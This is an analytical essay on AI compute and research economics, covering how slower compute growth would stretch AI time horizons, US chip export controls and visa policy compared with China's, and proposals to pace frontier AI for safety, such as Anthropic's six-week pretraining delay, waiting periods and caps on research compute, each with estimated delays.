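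AI agents make the budget harder to interpret, because money spent on the chips that run them is really spending on labour. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research used about 12% of its research compute in one week of July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). Counting 12% of its 2025 research compute as labour would lower compute's share of the budget from 59% to 52%. This correction is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use has recently doubled roughly every month.

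### If compute grows more slowly

Compute spending can't keep growing three- or fourfold a year indefinitely. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, from November 2025, estimates what a slowdown would do to AI's time horizon. In its main model, where experiment compute is the only input to better methods, the long-run growth rates are related by

$$g_{\text{horizon}} = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g_{\text{compute}}$$

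Here $\gamma$ is the percentage rise in the time horizon from 1% more training compute, and $\lambda/\beta$ is again the returns to research effort. Because both are constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the time horizon. The estimate of $\gamma$ is 0.454, so doubling training compute lengthens the time horizon by 37%.

The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. With the slowdown, AI reaches a one-month time horizon in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. If AI has to succeed 80% of the time instead of half the time, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. The delays are also longer if extra compute helps less as models grow, in which case a one-week time horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

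The forecast's dates already look too late because it assumed that time horizons doubled every seven months, but they have doubled every 131 days since 2023. The rule that progress slows in proportion to compute is more useful than the dates, though it leaves out any acceleration from AI systems doing research.

If the calculation includes human researchers and OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, the drop is about 45% instead of 50%. The calculation gives labour the elasticity of 0.67 that Ho and Whitfill used for compute, but this changes the result little. I estimate a drop of about 43% with the paper's elasticities and 47% with them swapped. Including researchers makes so little difference because their number grows slowly and because compute also goes directly into training.

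Growth in the supply of AI chips has already slowed. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI puts the 2023 rate at roughly sixfold. On a logarithmic scale, growth has fallen by about half. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

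AI progress hasn't slowed by half, partly because the leading laboratories are taking a growing share of the world's chips, which they can't do for long. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's compute at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 8.5% of a world total of roughly 20 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year, and if each dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute each year, its compute grows 4.5-fold. The world total grew 2.6-fold in the past year. At those rates, OpenAI alone would have a quarter of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027 and 44% a year later. Other laboratories are also growing, so these rates can't all last until then.

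The main model implies that if growth in training and experiment compute slowed from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, time horizons would grow 43% more slowly, doubling every 230 days instead of every 131. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, argues from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to compute growth.

AI labour could also keep growing faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than its raw compute. Continued growth would soften a slowdown if AI labour can replace experiments, but it would help much less if the two are complements.

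### Restricting chips or attracting researchers

A government can use the same formula to compare two policies. Suppose two countries have equally large research workforces, and one either halves its rival's research compute or persuades a tenth of its rival's researchers to move. The table shows how much its research output rises relative to the rival's:

| Policy | Compute elasticity 0.2 | Compute elasticity 2/3 |
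|---|---|---|
| Halve the rival's compute | 15% | 59% |
| Attract a tenth of its researchers | 17% | 7% |

With the lower elasticity, the policies are about equally effective. With the higher one, which better fits frontier laboratories, restricting chips works far better. Both results assume that the researchers who move are average. If the tenth who move did half of their country's research, attracting them would give a gain of 44% even with the higher elasticity. A recruitment policy should therefore aim at exceptional people.

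The main evidence for restricting chips is laboratories' budgets and Chinese developers' complaints about shortages. Recruitment has better historical support, since German universities recovered from bombing but not from losing scientists. However, none of that historical evidence comes from frontier AI.

#### American chip rules

The United States has required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200 and began to judge applications case by case. The H200 is as fast as an H100 at arithmetic and has more memory. The rule limited sales of each product in China to half the volume sold to American customers, and the looser policy did not cover Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still favours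 tight controls, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for "holding the line on export controls" while the United States negotiates with China on safety.

Controls can quickly reduce a country's share of the world's chips, even though they leave its existing chips in place, because the world's supply is growing so fast. If China gained no chips for a year while the world's stock grew 2.6-fold, its share would fall from about 14% to 5%. Real controls let much more through. ChinaTalk estimates that legal purchases from abroad provide only about a sixth of China's compute, while rented chips provide more than a third. A ban on sales that ignores rentals and smuggling would miss most of the supply.

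Controls also give Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from Huawei and to develop methods that need fewer chips, as DeepSeek did, and the rest of the world can use the methods they publish. American chipmakers lose revenue that could pay for research. I don't think selling chips freely would necessarily stop China from building its own chip industry, since the Chinese government wants one anyway. But the temporary lead from controls is worth less if they speed up the arrival of a competitor to Nvidia.

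#### Visas and recruitment

American policy on researchers has been moving away from what a talent strategy would require. The main visa for skilled workers, the H-1B, is limited to 85,000 a year across most private employers. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for workers abroad, for a year unless extended. The fee didn't apply to students who switched to the visa from inside the United States. A frontier laboratory can easily pay that for someone who costs it $1 million a year, but a university often can't. Universities are exempt from the annual limit but weren't exempt from the fee. Exceptional researchers can also apply for an O-1 visa, which has no annual limit.

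The fee therefore probably does the most harm before anyone knows which researchers will be exceptional. A 2020 rule also bars some Chinese graduate students with links to institutions that support China's military. It may prevent some transfers of sensitive technology, but it also turns away people who might have stayed for decades, as most of the Chinese researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's study did.

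China has been making it easier for researchers to move there. In October 2025 it introduced the K visa, which lets young people in science and technology come without sponsorship from a Chinese employer. Reuters reported in 2023 that a government programme called Qiming offered established scientists signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan (about $420,000 to $700,000). The share of Chinese NeurIPS authors who return after a foreign graduate degree has more than doubled since 2019, but better jobs and American visa rules may explain this just as well as recruitment programmes do.

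Visa policy usually works slowly. In Stanford HAI's data, restoring the net inflow of AI authors and inventors to its 2022 peak would add about 3,600 people a year, or 1.6% of the American total. With a labour elasticity of one-third, that raises research output by only about 0.5% a year. The effect could be larger, because the data may miss many people moving from China and newcomers may be much better than average. Hiring a few leading researchers can help within months, whereas educating new ones takes years.

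Attracting researchers adds to the country's own research instead of only reducing someone else's, as restricting chips does. But it carries some risk of espionage, and researchers who later go home take what they have learned with them. That can help a rival, but the rival would also keep those researchers if the country turned them away.

### Limiting compute for safety

Some governments and companies want to slow frontier AI until they can make it safer. The simplest rule would cap the compute for a training run. But training would keep getting more efficient if researchers could go on experimenting. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, a model trained at the cap would have ten times the effective compute of one trained at the same cap a year earlier. To keep capabilities constant, regulators would have to cut the cap to a tenth of its level every year. The gains might be smaller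 under a cap, because some methods help more as training runs grow.

A cap also frees chips for other uses. If final runs take 10% of a laboratory's research compute, stopping them would allow 11% more experiments. Barnett found that many past innovations needed little compute, which also suggests that research could continue under a cap, though recent innovations have needed much more.

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. He calls the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

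The AI Futures Project thinks that waiting six weeks to start the run will have little effect on capabilities. In the group's model, the wait delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Research continues during that time, so the company can use better methods when it starts the run. It may also have more chips by then.

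The delay's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment, and six weeks of work on those could still be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have otherwise. Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have moved its chips to later stages of training anyway.

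Limits on research itself have larger estimated effects. One option is a waiting period, during which a company can't use a new model to develop more capable ones. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is trying 14. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that the effect is modest because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.)

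Another option is to cap all the compute used to make models more capable, including compute for experiments and AI research agents. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping this at 15% of a company's compute, with independent auditors checking the company's records.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay (Lifland) | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
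| 14-day waiting period (Lifland) | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period (Lifland) | Full automation of AI research | 2 months |
| 60-day waiting period (Gould and Bostock) | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15% cap on capabilities research (Larsen and Dean) | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

The milestones differ, so the delays aren't strictly comparable. The estimates also aren't independent, since Gould and Bostock use the AI Futures Project's model and the others come from the project. But the ordering is plausible, because the measures that restrict more of the research process cause longer delays.

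Tadepalli's formula gives a rough check on the last estimate. Larsen and Dean's illustrative company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, so a 15% cap would cut that compute by a factor of 4.3. If research labour stayed the same, software progress would fall to 52% of its previous rate. If AI agents running on the capped chips did all the work, it would fall to 23%. So a cap on research compute slows progress more as AI does more of the research. If progress came mainly from human researchers running small experiments, even this cap would slow it much less.

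Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested setting a minimum for perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. This avoids one weakness of a compute cap, because a company that finds a more efficient method reaches the limit with less compute. But *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that companies could still improve models through later training. They could also save up better pretraining methods and use them all when the limit ended, or a rival could steal those methods. The paper still supports the proposal, preferably with limits on algorithmic research as well.

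Any slowdown that applies only to American companies uses up some of their lead over China. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the US can accept this loss because its real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute, not a few months' lead in research. This depends on export controls holding and on how each country divides its chips, since ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total, 2.8 million H100-equivalents, is larger than OpenAI's 1.7 million. Lifland thinks that making AI safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and so probably requires an agreement with China.
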